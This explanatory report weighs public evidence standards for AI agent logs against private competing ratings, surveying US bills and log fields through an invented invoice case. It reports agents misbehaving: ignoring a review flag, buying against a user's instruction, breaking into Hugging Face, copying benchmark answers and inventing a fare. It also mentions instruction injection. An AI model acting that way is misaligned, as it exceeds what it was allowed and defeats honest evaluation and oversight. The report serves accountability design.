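# Public Evidence Standards and Private Ratings for AI Agents

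## The proposal and the alternatives to it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment service. The share of these tools that change things in the world, by editing files, running code or carrying out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

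Who should check AI agents, and on what evidence, is an open question. Under one proposal, the law would set what an agent must record and in what form, and competing private organisations would use those records to judge the agent. The main alternative is a single official score, which a public regulator would calculate by one method and publish. Current practice mostly follows neither, since the companies that build AI systems largely decide what outsiders can examine.

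### An invoice in five stages

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' errors to their causes, describes a company that lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent approves a $45,000 invoice from a consultancy. This report adds the suppositions that the invoice is paid and that the consultancy never did the work.

The agent in that paper followed a written procedure that did not require the procurement department to review an invoice of this size. A newer policy required review above $25,000, but nobody had updated the procedure. The agent looked up the supplier in a database, which returned "approved", "low risk" and a flag marking the supplier for procurement review. The procedure did not mention the flag, so the agent ignored it. It then matched the invoice to a purchase order for the same amount and continued, although procurement had not yet approved that order.

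Between this run and any consequence for the agent's maker lie five stages: action, record, access, judgement and use.

The action is the payment, and some of its causes lie outside the AI model, in the harness (the tools, instructions, memory and budget that turn a model into an agent). The out-of-date instructions came from the deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, and the developer that built the agent may never have seen them. Someone who examined only the model would miss the problem.

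The record is a log of the inputs, steps, tool calls, approvals and results of one run. A bank statement shows the company only that $45,000 is gone, but an outsider can use the log to find the stale procedure, the ignored flag and the missing approval. To do this across many products, outsiders need logs from different makers to follow a common logging schema, meaning a fixed list of fields and formats. Srikumar and Nguyen want the schema to include which model ran, which tools it called and which data it touched.

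Access concerns who may read the log, and often different parties hold separate logs. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a customer who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, yet nothing in them links the charge to the task. In the invoice case, the bank, the deployer and the developer could likewise each hold part of the record.

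An evaluator is an outside organisation that examines an agent and judges it. A rating is that judgement published in a short form, such as a grade, a score or a pass. Honest evaluators could disagree about the invoice. One might blame the stale document and pass the agent, while another might hold that a competent agent stops when a database flags a supplier for review.

Evaluators could also disagree about what to count. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 AI models run online shops for a simulated year in which about a quarter of the suppliers turned fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,425, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at avoiding fraud and middling on profit. An evaluator who ranks by profit and one who ranks by fraud avoidance would recommend different purchasing agents based on the same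 logs.

The last stage is use. A buyer keeps or drops the product, an insurer sets a premium, and a court asks whether the company took reasonable care.

### Who controls each stage

Different bodies can control different stages of an audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and divides auditing into designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three stages. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. For AI agents, three designs account for most of the options.

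| Stage | Developer's choice (today's usual practice) | Single regulator score | The split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Developer and deployer run the agent | Same | Same |
| Record | Developer or deployer decides what to log | Regulator asks for what its method needs | A public evidence standard fixes content and format |
| Access | Developer grants it by contract | Regulator has it by law | Evaluators have it on terms in the standard |
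| Judgement | An evaluator that the developer picks | Regulator, by one method | Competing evaluators, each by its own method |
| Use | Buyers, insurers and courts see what the developer releases | All rely on one score | Each relies on the ratings it trusts |

On the first design, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developers of the most advanced models largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how readers interpret the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading developers, reports that as of December 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Contracts were typically confidential and made to order, and some developers did not name the evaluators they had used.

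Access to leading developers has since improved. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, though Kalkar and colleagues already see tensions over what those evaluators may publish. This does little for the company with the invoice, which needs the agent checked in the company's own setting and with its own instructions. Developers rarely give deployers the information that such a check requires.

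The case for a single regulator score is strongest where mistakes hurt outsiders and checking is hard. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies were more involved where information is sensitive, verification is costly, risks are uncertain and third parties could suffer serious harm. They want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially tests that need inside access. But they would leave much other auditing to private firms under public oversight, and they did not measure which regimes work best, so their study only partly supports an official monopoly.

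*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, goes further and recommends one independent body that both develops the evidence for responsible use of general-purpose AI and decides when that evidence is sufficient. Expertise is scarce, and a single institution can pool it and build public, authoritative knowledge. A supporter could add that a single score gives every buyer the same basis for comparison and prevents developers from seeking a more lenient evaluator.

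The same paper acknowledges the drawback that the body doing the evaluations may become the only one able to check them. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar complaint about a US framework in which the National Security Agency helps set classified benchmarks and also makes the final decision on which models meet them, with no outside experts to correct the agency's errors.

Supporters of private judgement point first to the limits of government. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with new models, and that leaving most audits to private bodies also keeps power over AI oversight from concentrating in one institution. Under its proposal, public authorities would still set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent audits. The paper adds that people want audits for different reasons, and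 that one kind of audit cannot serve them all equally well. In the invoice example, an insurer wants to know how often such payments happen and how large they are, whereas a court wants to know what this company did about the risk.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, come closest to the proposed split between public evidence standards and private ratings. They want standardised disclosures about AI systems to inform the decisions of insurers, auditors, buyers and investors, who have money at stake and so have reason to read them carefully. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

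If several evaluators can read the same log, a rival can check a lenient rating against the evidence step by step, which private auditing under confidential contracts does not allow. This is probably the best argument for the split. But the split does not settle who picks the evaluator or who pays. If the developer still does both, it can sound out several evaluators and use only the most favourable verdict, a practice called rating shopping.

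### Regulatory markets and verification organisations

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), a preprint that first circulated in December 2019, set out an earlier version of the idea of competing private judges under public rules. In it, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments create a market in regulation. They distinguished this from self-regulation mainly on the ground that the government, not the industry, decides what regulation must achieve.

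*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023; journal version 2026) states the proposal more fully. It starts from two shortcomings, which it calls the technical deficit and the democratic deficit. The first is that governments have trouble turning their aims into technical requirements quickly enough. The second is that industry standards bodies, which can supply technical detail, don't answer to voters, although many choices about AI are choices about values.

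Their remedy has four steps:

- The government sets an outcome, either as a number or as a principle.
- It licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its approach achieves the outcome.
- Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, and may switch.
- The government keeps measuring results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

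For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might require access to the vehicles' data and use machine learning to spot risky driving, while another might devise a different method. They would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because the licence sets the level of safety they must all deliver. The government would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

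Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the weak point of private regulation, which is that regulators want clients and may help them cheat if the government does not look closely. They cite as warnings the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

Fathom, a US nonprofit, has promoted a lighter version of this model. Hadfield gave the keynote at the workshop behind Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. Fathom initially wanted state attorneys general to license "Multi-stakeholder Regulatory Organizations", which it now calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a model in which a government sets goals for safety and risk, and IVOs develop the technical criteria for judging whether a company has met them. Companies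 volunteer for certification.

The reward for passing is partly legal. Fathom proposes giving the company either evidence it can use in litigation or a rebuttable presumption of compliance, which means a court assumes the company met the standard until the other side proves otherwise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) similarly proposes voluntary private certification in exchange for protection from some lawsuits.

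Fathom argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that verification should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic. Although it advocates competition, it concedes that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better than the compulsory one. This concession fits the finding of Stein and colleagues that public bodies do more where harm could be severe.

### Public outcomes or public evidence

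Regulatory markets, IVOs and the split are easy to confuse because all three rely on competing private evaluators. Regulatory markets and IVOs set the outcome publicly and leave the methods to private bodies, whereas the split sets the evidence standards publicly and leaves the verdict to private bodies.

Hadfield and Clark's example outcomes include how often fraudulent transactions are approved. A government could cap that at, say, one payment in 10,000, and each licensed regulator would have to keep its clients under the cap, using whatever records it thought useful. Under the split, the law would instead set an evidence standard, a public rule on what the log must record, in what schema and for how long, how the keeper must protect it, and who may see it. For the invoice, the log would have to include the procedure that the agent read, the database's responses, the approvals and the payment.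 Evaluators and the people who rely on them would decide how many fraudulent payments are too many.

Fathom prefers outcome standards because they define what counts as safe enough, which the split between public evidence standards and private ratings leaves open. On Hadfield and Clark's reasoning, the split risks bringing back the democratic deficit, because private evaluators and their customers would decide how much harm is tolerable, including harm to people who never chose the product.

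But a government can enforce an outcome only if it can measure it. Police can count car crashes because they happen in public, while a fraudulent payment may show up only in the deployer's own files. Kalkar and colleagues point out that often nobody collects information on what happens when AI tools are used in practice. A cap on fraudulent payments would then depend on figures from the companies subject to the cap. So outcome rules for agents may need an evidence standard anyway, and a legislature could start with that standard and add a threshold once it had the data to choose one.

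Five tests bear on the choice between the designs:

- Accuracy: does a good rating go with fewer bad payments in later runs?
- Resistance to gaming: can a developer get a better rating without building a better agent?
- Comparability: can a buyer set two agents from different makers side by side?
- Cost: what do logging, storage and evaluation add to the price of using an agent? Srikumar and Nguyen warn that for a bank using agents to take on new clients, keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical.
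- Speed of adaptation: how soon can the method of judgement change when agents change?

No design is likely to be best on all five. A more detailed log should make ratings more accurate, but it costs more to keep. A single official method makes scores easy to compare, but it also gives every developer the same fixed target to train for.

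## How current laws and proposals divide the work

In 2026 American lawmakers dealt separately with what AI agents should record and who may judge AI systems. A few bills and one industry scheme address what agents should record. More measures address who may judge AI systems, including all those below that have become law. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights organisation, surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans that concern outside assessment.

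The table lists the main measures. For most of the laws, it follows the comparison by Kalkar and colleagues, which covers the period up to October 2026. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most advanced AI models.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who approves evaluators | Is outside assessment compulsory? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US House) | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for others | Nobody | No | Introduced September 2026 |
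| SAFE (industry) | Organisations that join | Nobody | No | Draft, open for comment |
| AI AGENT Act (US Senate) | Providers of consumer agents; large online platforms | Federal Trade Commission | No, but providers must register | Introduced July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | The state agency; evaluators that seek designation | Government Operations Agency | No | Law; takes effect January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Same agency keeps the register | Auditors must register by 2029 | Law |
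| Connecticut HB 5222 | Companies that volunteer | Department of Consumer Protection | No | Law; pilot scheme |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Yes, every year from 2028 | Law |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission | Nobody | No | Law; study only |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers | US Commerce Department | Yes, twice a year | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Large and very large frontier developers | US Commerce Department | Yes | Introduced July 2026 |
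| White House accord | Six companies, by promise | Nobody | Promised, with no legal force | Signed September 2026 |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any federal bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Proposals about the record

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, wrote the Stop Rogue AI Act after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The bill would give the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to publish standards for deploying agents securely. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do and a continuous inventory of every agent an organisation runs. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but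 companies bidding for new federal contracts would have to meet them.

Logs may be a small part of this bill. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), lists inventories, proof of who built and operates each agent, real-time monitoring and the power to cut off an agent's access, but does not mention logs. The company in the invoice example already knew it had a payments agent, so it would learn little from an inventory. The bill mainly aims to let organisations see the agents on their own networks, and neither account of it mentions a right for outside evaluators to read the logs.

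The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has drafted a scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which specifies in more detail what to keep. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that members would preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials after an incident. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. These requirements would apply whether or not anyone intended the incident, and even if the agent mistook a real system for a simulated one.

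Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. A flight recorder runs on every flight, but SAFE's duty to preserve evidence starts with an incident. Most incidents on its list are security failures, such as entering another organisation's system without authorisation or breaching confidential information. The agent that paid the $45,000 invoice did neither, so SAFE would probably not require anyone to keep the log. SAFE would analyse the reports itself, with government agencies as "non-controlling observers". The draft does not provide for rival evaluators to work from the same evidence.

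Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to joining the two halves. It covers agents that shop, post or manage accounts for consumers on large online platforms. The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines these platforms as those with more than 50 million US customers in a month. Such an agent would have to keep real-time records of what it does for its user and supply them on request. NIST would have 180 days to identify open protocols, or write model standards, for several purposes, including auditable records of agents' actions.

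The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could recognise several private certification bodies to judge agents. Each body would publish its own standards, which would have to meet or exceed the duties in the Act, and would periodically check agents against them. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the introduced version kept both the record-keeping duty and third-party certification, and that it was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee.

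So the bill combines a compulsory record with more than one private judge. It still differs from the split in important ways:

- The draft gives the records to the user, with no matching right for evaluators, and it exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete.
- An agent's provider must register with the FTC, but can do so by vouching for itself, and the FTC may review the registration without any private body taking part.
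- A certificate would show that an agent meets the Act's duties. It would not tell a buyer which of two certified agents is better.

The bill would also leave out most agents that work inside companies. The duty to keep records would apply to the invoice agent only if it also acted for a user on a large consumer platform.

### State laws about evaluators

California and Illinois have each enacted one half of a compulsory audit system. California will approve evaluators, but hiring them is voluntary. Illinois requires developers to undergo audits, without state approval of the auditors.

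Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants must propose the benchmarks and methods they would use, so two designated IVOs could judge the same system differently. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change in its funding that bears on its independence. The agency must set up procedures for suspending IVOs for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misstatements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

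California's SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or deploying AI in the state, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also presents the framework as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Some accounts make the law sound stronger than it is. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements", and Kalkar and colleagues treat 2028 as the date by which IVOs must hold a designation, though in the enacted text it is the agency's deadline for writing the criteria. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

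Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but Kalkar and colleagues' comparison shows no public body that designates them. The first Illinois audits could therefore happen before California has designated any IVOs.

The Illinois audit is also narrow. According to the law firm Akerman, auditors will determine whether developers follow their own stated safety protocols. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish such protocols but had no clear way to check compliance, so the Illinois audit fills a gap. Still, a developer with modest protocols could pass more easily than one with ambitious protocols that it sometimes fails to follow.

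Connecticut's HB 5222 creates a pilot scheme in which the state can choose up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Assessment is voluntary, and companies that pass get some help in civil cases. The scheme is close to the model that Fathom promotes. Virginia's HB 797 only commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful there. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would have the state attorney general license IVOs that choose which risks to assess.

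Most of the compulsory schemes are a poor fit for agents. Kalkar and colleagues classify the Illinois law and both federal frontier proposals as aimed at models and catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot concerns whole systems, and California's law covers both systems and models. An Illinois audit could find the developer's protocols for preventing catastrophes in order without examining the outdated procedure that led to the invoice payment. The deployer wrote that procedure, and the law does not bind deployers.

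### Federal proposals and the accord

The two main federal proposals would combine licensing with compulsory assessment. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, license IVOs to audit frontier developers twice a year. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that the draft would also override state law for three years, and Kalkar and colleagues specify that this would affect some state laws on AI governance. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" and about the data that developers would have to share.

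The same two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it going to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. The bill sorts developers by size:

- Large frontier developers would undergo annual independent audits of whether they comply with their own published safety framework, according to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service.
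- Very large ones would have to retain a licensed IVO, which would assess them at least every six months. PolicyRisk, another tracking service, gives thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

In the upper tier, the IVO would also assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards achieve an acceptable level of protection against catastrophic risk, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026). A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could satisfy the lower tier and fail the upper one. The IVO would see unredacted material for this assessment. The proposal goes further than the Illinois law on access and judgement, but its provisions concern a developer's risk management, not a standard log of each agent's runs.

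The White House took a different course. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

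1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it gains access to technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

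The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, in Axios, the accord formalises self-regulation as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. It leaves open the possibility of later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

It also leaves the third layer almost undefined. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out that the accord does not establish who qualifies as an evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but her description of the gap is accurate. A developer could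 hire a friendly auditor to answer a narrow question and still say that it had kept its promise.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from government

Both companies signed the accord, but they differ on what government should do beyond it. Anthropic wants government to decide which evaluators qualify, and perhaps later to take over their work. OpenAI appears to prefer that government set the audit method while each developer hires its own auditor.

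Anthropic's arrangement would let evaluators keep different methods, but government would control entry to the field. If government later replaced them, the result would be close to a single regulator score. OpenAI's arrangement would have every auditor apply the same method, which should make results easier to compare but would leave auditors fewer ways to compete other than on price, speed and how leniently they interpret the evidence. Splitting public evidence standards from private ratings would standardise the log instead of the method.

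Anthropic wants public involvement, but within limits. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill the company put to Congress, under which government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold was an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. It would take more than 22,000 bogus invoices of $45,000 each to reach the financial threshold, and even then the case would have to fit one of those categories.

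MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The Illinois audit partly fits OpenAI's preference, since no public body designates the auditor. But auditors there check each developer against its own protocols, and a government-set method would be stricter if it also set the passing standard.

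### Whether it is too early to designate evaluators

BSA, a trade group for software companies, argues that it is too early to designate evaluators. There is good evidence for part of this objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which does not share BSA's commercial interest, says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement on the key risks. Kalkar and colleagues favour IVOs, but they also warn that the push for them is moving faster than the work of designing them. They report that there are few qualified evaluators, and that many of them already work for frontier developers or for the evaluators those developers hire. A government that issued licences today might give official standing to a small group of people who share the same methods and blind spots.

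Supporters think waiting is riskier. Fathom (2026), welcoming the FRONTIER Act, argues that AI models' capabilities are outpacing people's ability to keep them in check as the models begin to act on their own. McNerney defends California's law on the grounds that the federal government is unable or unwilling to assess the risks itself. A designation system can also include ways to correct mistakes. California's agency must revise its criteria as technology and practice change, and Ohio's bill would let the state revoke an IVO's licence once its methods become obsolete.

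BSA's objection is strongest against the FRONTIER Act, which would allow 180 days to write the licensing rules and then require the largest developers to use the licensees. It is much weaker against California's law, which allows more than a year to write the criteria, requires consultation with safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and does not make anyone buy an audit. A delay also would not keep unproven evaluators out of the market, because Illinois and the accord already send developers to outside auditors whom no public body has approved. Published criteria would at least give buyers something to check those auditors against.

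### No enacted measure joins the two halves

None of these five state laws combines a compulsory log for AI agents with a market of competing ratings. California's SB 813 does not require anyone to log an agent's actions. The documents it requires come from IVOs and concern the IVOs themselves. Virginia's law orders a study. Kalkar and colleagues' comparison lists no logging duty for Illinois, Connecticut or California's AB 1405, though a summary of that kind could omit a minor record-keeping clause. The comparison also covers only laws on AI evaluators, so it would not include older rules, such as those that make banks keep records of payments whether a person or an AI agent sends them. The EU's AI Act does impose logging duties on high-risk systems, but it requires checks that those systems conform with the law and does not set up competing ratings.

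Private evaluators already sell assessments of AI agents, before there is a legal standard. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the US accountants' body, and a company called AIUC, which combines a conventional audit of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents and repeats the tests every quarter. No common rule determines what evidence these evaluators see.

This division of work could arise without a single law that creates it. If the Stop Rogue AI Act passed, a federal contractor might keep agent logs in a format that NIST recommended, and could then show them to two IVOs designated in California, each with its own method. The steps after logging would be voluntary, so the contractor would decide whether to ask for a rating, which evaluators to approach and how much of the log they could read.

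## What a common agent log would record

The Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI AGENT Act would both leave NIST to work out what an agent's log should contain. Engineers and standards bodies have already drafted several proposals. Most include a session identifier and a list of tool calls, but they differ on how much content to keep and whether human approvals get their own field.

### What final scores hide

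Most tests of AI agents report only whether the agent completed each task. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that such scores aren't credible unless someone reads the logs too. A buyer who relies on a score assumes that it measures the agent's ability, that this ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent does no harm while working. The paper gives cases in which logs showed each assumption to be wrong.

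Some scores were too high because agents found the answers. Web research agents copied the test's answers from a public site, and coding agents looked up a bug's eventual fix in the project's history. Other scores were too low. A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on HCAST, a set of software tasks, by 16%. Logs also showed agents charging or refunding customers more than double the correct amount, which a pass-or-fail score would count the same as a harmless mistake.

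Kirgis and colleagues then examined τ-Bench Airline, a test with 50 customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow the airline's written policy. Using logs from 13 models, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy; eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Once they removed these tasks, the average rate at which agents passed a task on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

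The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when a customer pressed for something the policy forbade, though the two models scored about the same. An airline that relied on the scores could have chosen GPT-4 Turbo and paid many refunds it didn't owe.

The test's designers should have written some tasks better, and faulty tasks should be repaired or dropped. But designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will take, and the researchers found the faults by reading logs. A more serious objection to reading logs is that it introduces errors too. The researchers used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as automated judges, which flagged 35 and 33 tasks as faulty, while the researchers settled on 25 by hand, so people still need to check what an automated judge finds.

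### The fields and the questions they answer

An evaluator who wanted to judge a run, and not just its result, would need roughly these fields:

| Field | Question it lets an evaluator answer |
|---|---|
| Run and agent identity | Which agent did this, and which entries belong to the same run? |
| Model and harness version | Is this the same agent that someone tested? |
| Who authorised the task | For whom was the agent acting, and could that person give the order? |
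| Instructions | What did the deployer and the user tell the agent to do? |
| Tool calls and their arguments | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| Tool responses | What information did the agent have when it acted? |
| Permissions | Did the agent stay within its limits, and were the limits sensible? |
| Human approvals | Who approved which action, and did they do so beforehand? |
| Changes in the outside world | Did the action take effect, and can anyone reverse it? |
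| Errors | What went wrong, and did the agent retry, stop or ask for help? |
| Cost and time | Was the agent worth using, and did it run out of budget? |
| Outcome | How did the run end, and who judged it a success? |

Many useful checks compare two fields. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of such checks, developed under an internship programme of India's technology ministry. Comparing the user's request with the prompt the model received can show that someone inserted an instruction along the way. Comparing a tool's response with the agent's final answer can show where an error began. If a flight search returns a fare of $5,000 and the agent reports $1,000, the agent, not the search tool, made up the figure. Without the tool's response, an evaluator would know only that the customer got the wrong price.

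The log needs to record more about an approval than a yes or no. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical case in which a company says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to an outside address after someone clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The company's policy requires a separate authorisation server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, but the server has no such permission on file. The click shows that someone using that account confirmed something, but not that they approved sending this document to this address. For a payment, the log would have to tie the approval to the supplier and the amount.

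Records of cost and time help to explain why agents fail. An agent that stops at a spending limit has failed for a different reason from one that never understood the task. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which agents' performance on cybersecurity tests kept improving as they were allowed to process more text, up to 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). If a log omits the budget, readers may conclude that an agent was incapable when its budget was too small.

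### A log of the $45,000 payment

The following log is an invented record of the invoice payment, with made-up names, versions, times and limits.

```
run:           PAY-0412
agent:         purchasing agent 3.1
model:         model M, August release
harness:       payment desk 7.4
authorised by: head of accounts payable
task:          process invoice 8831
instructions:  invoice procedure, version 4 (copy attached)
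permissions:   read suppliers; read orders; pay up to $50,000

09:14:02  tool call  find supplier: Consultancy A
09:14:03  response   approved; low risk; procurement review: yes
09:14:05  tool call  find purchase order for invoice 8831
09:14:06  response   $45,000; procurement approval: pending
09:14:10  tool call  pay Consultancy A $45,000
09:14:12  response   accepted; bank reference 77120

approvals:     none
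changes:       $45,000 left the operating account
errors:        none
cost and time: $0.11; 10 seconds
outcome:       completed
```

The last lines show that the agent finished its task in ten seconds without an error. It would have passed a test that checked only whether the supplier received the money.

The lines above them let an evaluator work out what went wrong. The agent was following version 4 of the procedure, and the attached copy shows that this version did not call for a review. The agent received a flag for procurement review seven seconds before paying, and three seconds later it learned that procurement had not yet approved the order. It had permission to pay up to $50,000, so nothing in the harness stopped it from paying without anyone's approval.

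Now suppose that the log lacks two fields, the instructions and the supplier database's response:

```
instructions:  [missing]
09:14:03  response   [missing]
```

Without the instructions, an evaluator can't tell whether the agent followed a bad procedure or departed from a good one. The evaluator also can't establish from the log that the agent received the review flag if the database's response is missing, because someone might have added the flag after the database responded that morning. The evaluator can still conclude that the agent paid while the order was awaiting approval.

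These gaps matter for a rating because an out-of-date procedure is mainly a problem for this one deployer, whereas a habit of ignoring flags would worry every customer. For cases like this, Zhao recommends a verdict of "undecidable" that names the missing record. A missing entry doesn't prove that the event never happened, so an evaluator who reported a violation would be guessing.

### Why the log must name the harness

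Two agents that run on the same model can behave quite differently if their harnesses differ. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis by Epoch, an AI research organisation, which found that changing the harness raised leading models' performance on a coding test by as much as 20%. In another case, researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. Some developers also tune their models to work with their own harness, so a weak result in another harness may be poor evidence of how well the product that customers buy performs.

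Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a session log in which the harness's name and version are mandatory and the model's name is optional. Both work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases and would gain from demand for such records. Their example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They argue that isolation from the internet, access to tools and the boundary of the task were features of the harness, not of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). No one could tell from a log that named only the model which of these protections had been in place.

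Omitting the model also seems a mistake, since a developer can replace it without changing the harness. A new harness for the purchasing agent could refuse to pay any order that procurement had not approved, which would make the agent safer with no change to the model. Under the old harness, a new model might stop at review flags where the previous one did not. In either case, a rating of the earlier combination would no longer describe the product, so an evaluator needs to know both.

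### Records of tests and records of work

A common format for test results already exists. It is called Every Eval Ever, and it is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation. The format records the model, test, settings and score for each result, which helps readers compare scores that different organisations published in different forms.

A log of an agent at work needs to record different things from a log of a test. A test has a task set, a grader and usually a correct answer. AgentAudit, for example, checks each tool's response against a hidden set of true values and compares the agent's plan with an expected one. Invoice 8831 had no such answer key. But a real payment has an owner who authorised it, limits on what the agent may spend, people who could have approved it and money that leaves an account. A test in a simulated company may have none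 of these, or only imitations of them.

The two kinds of record are most useful together, because an evaluator can then check whether an agent that resisted fraud in tests also resists it at work. This check requires both records to identify the same model and harness versions. Otherwise, a good test result and a bad payment might come from different products with the same name.

### What EU law requires

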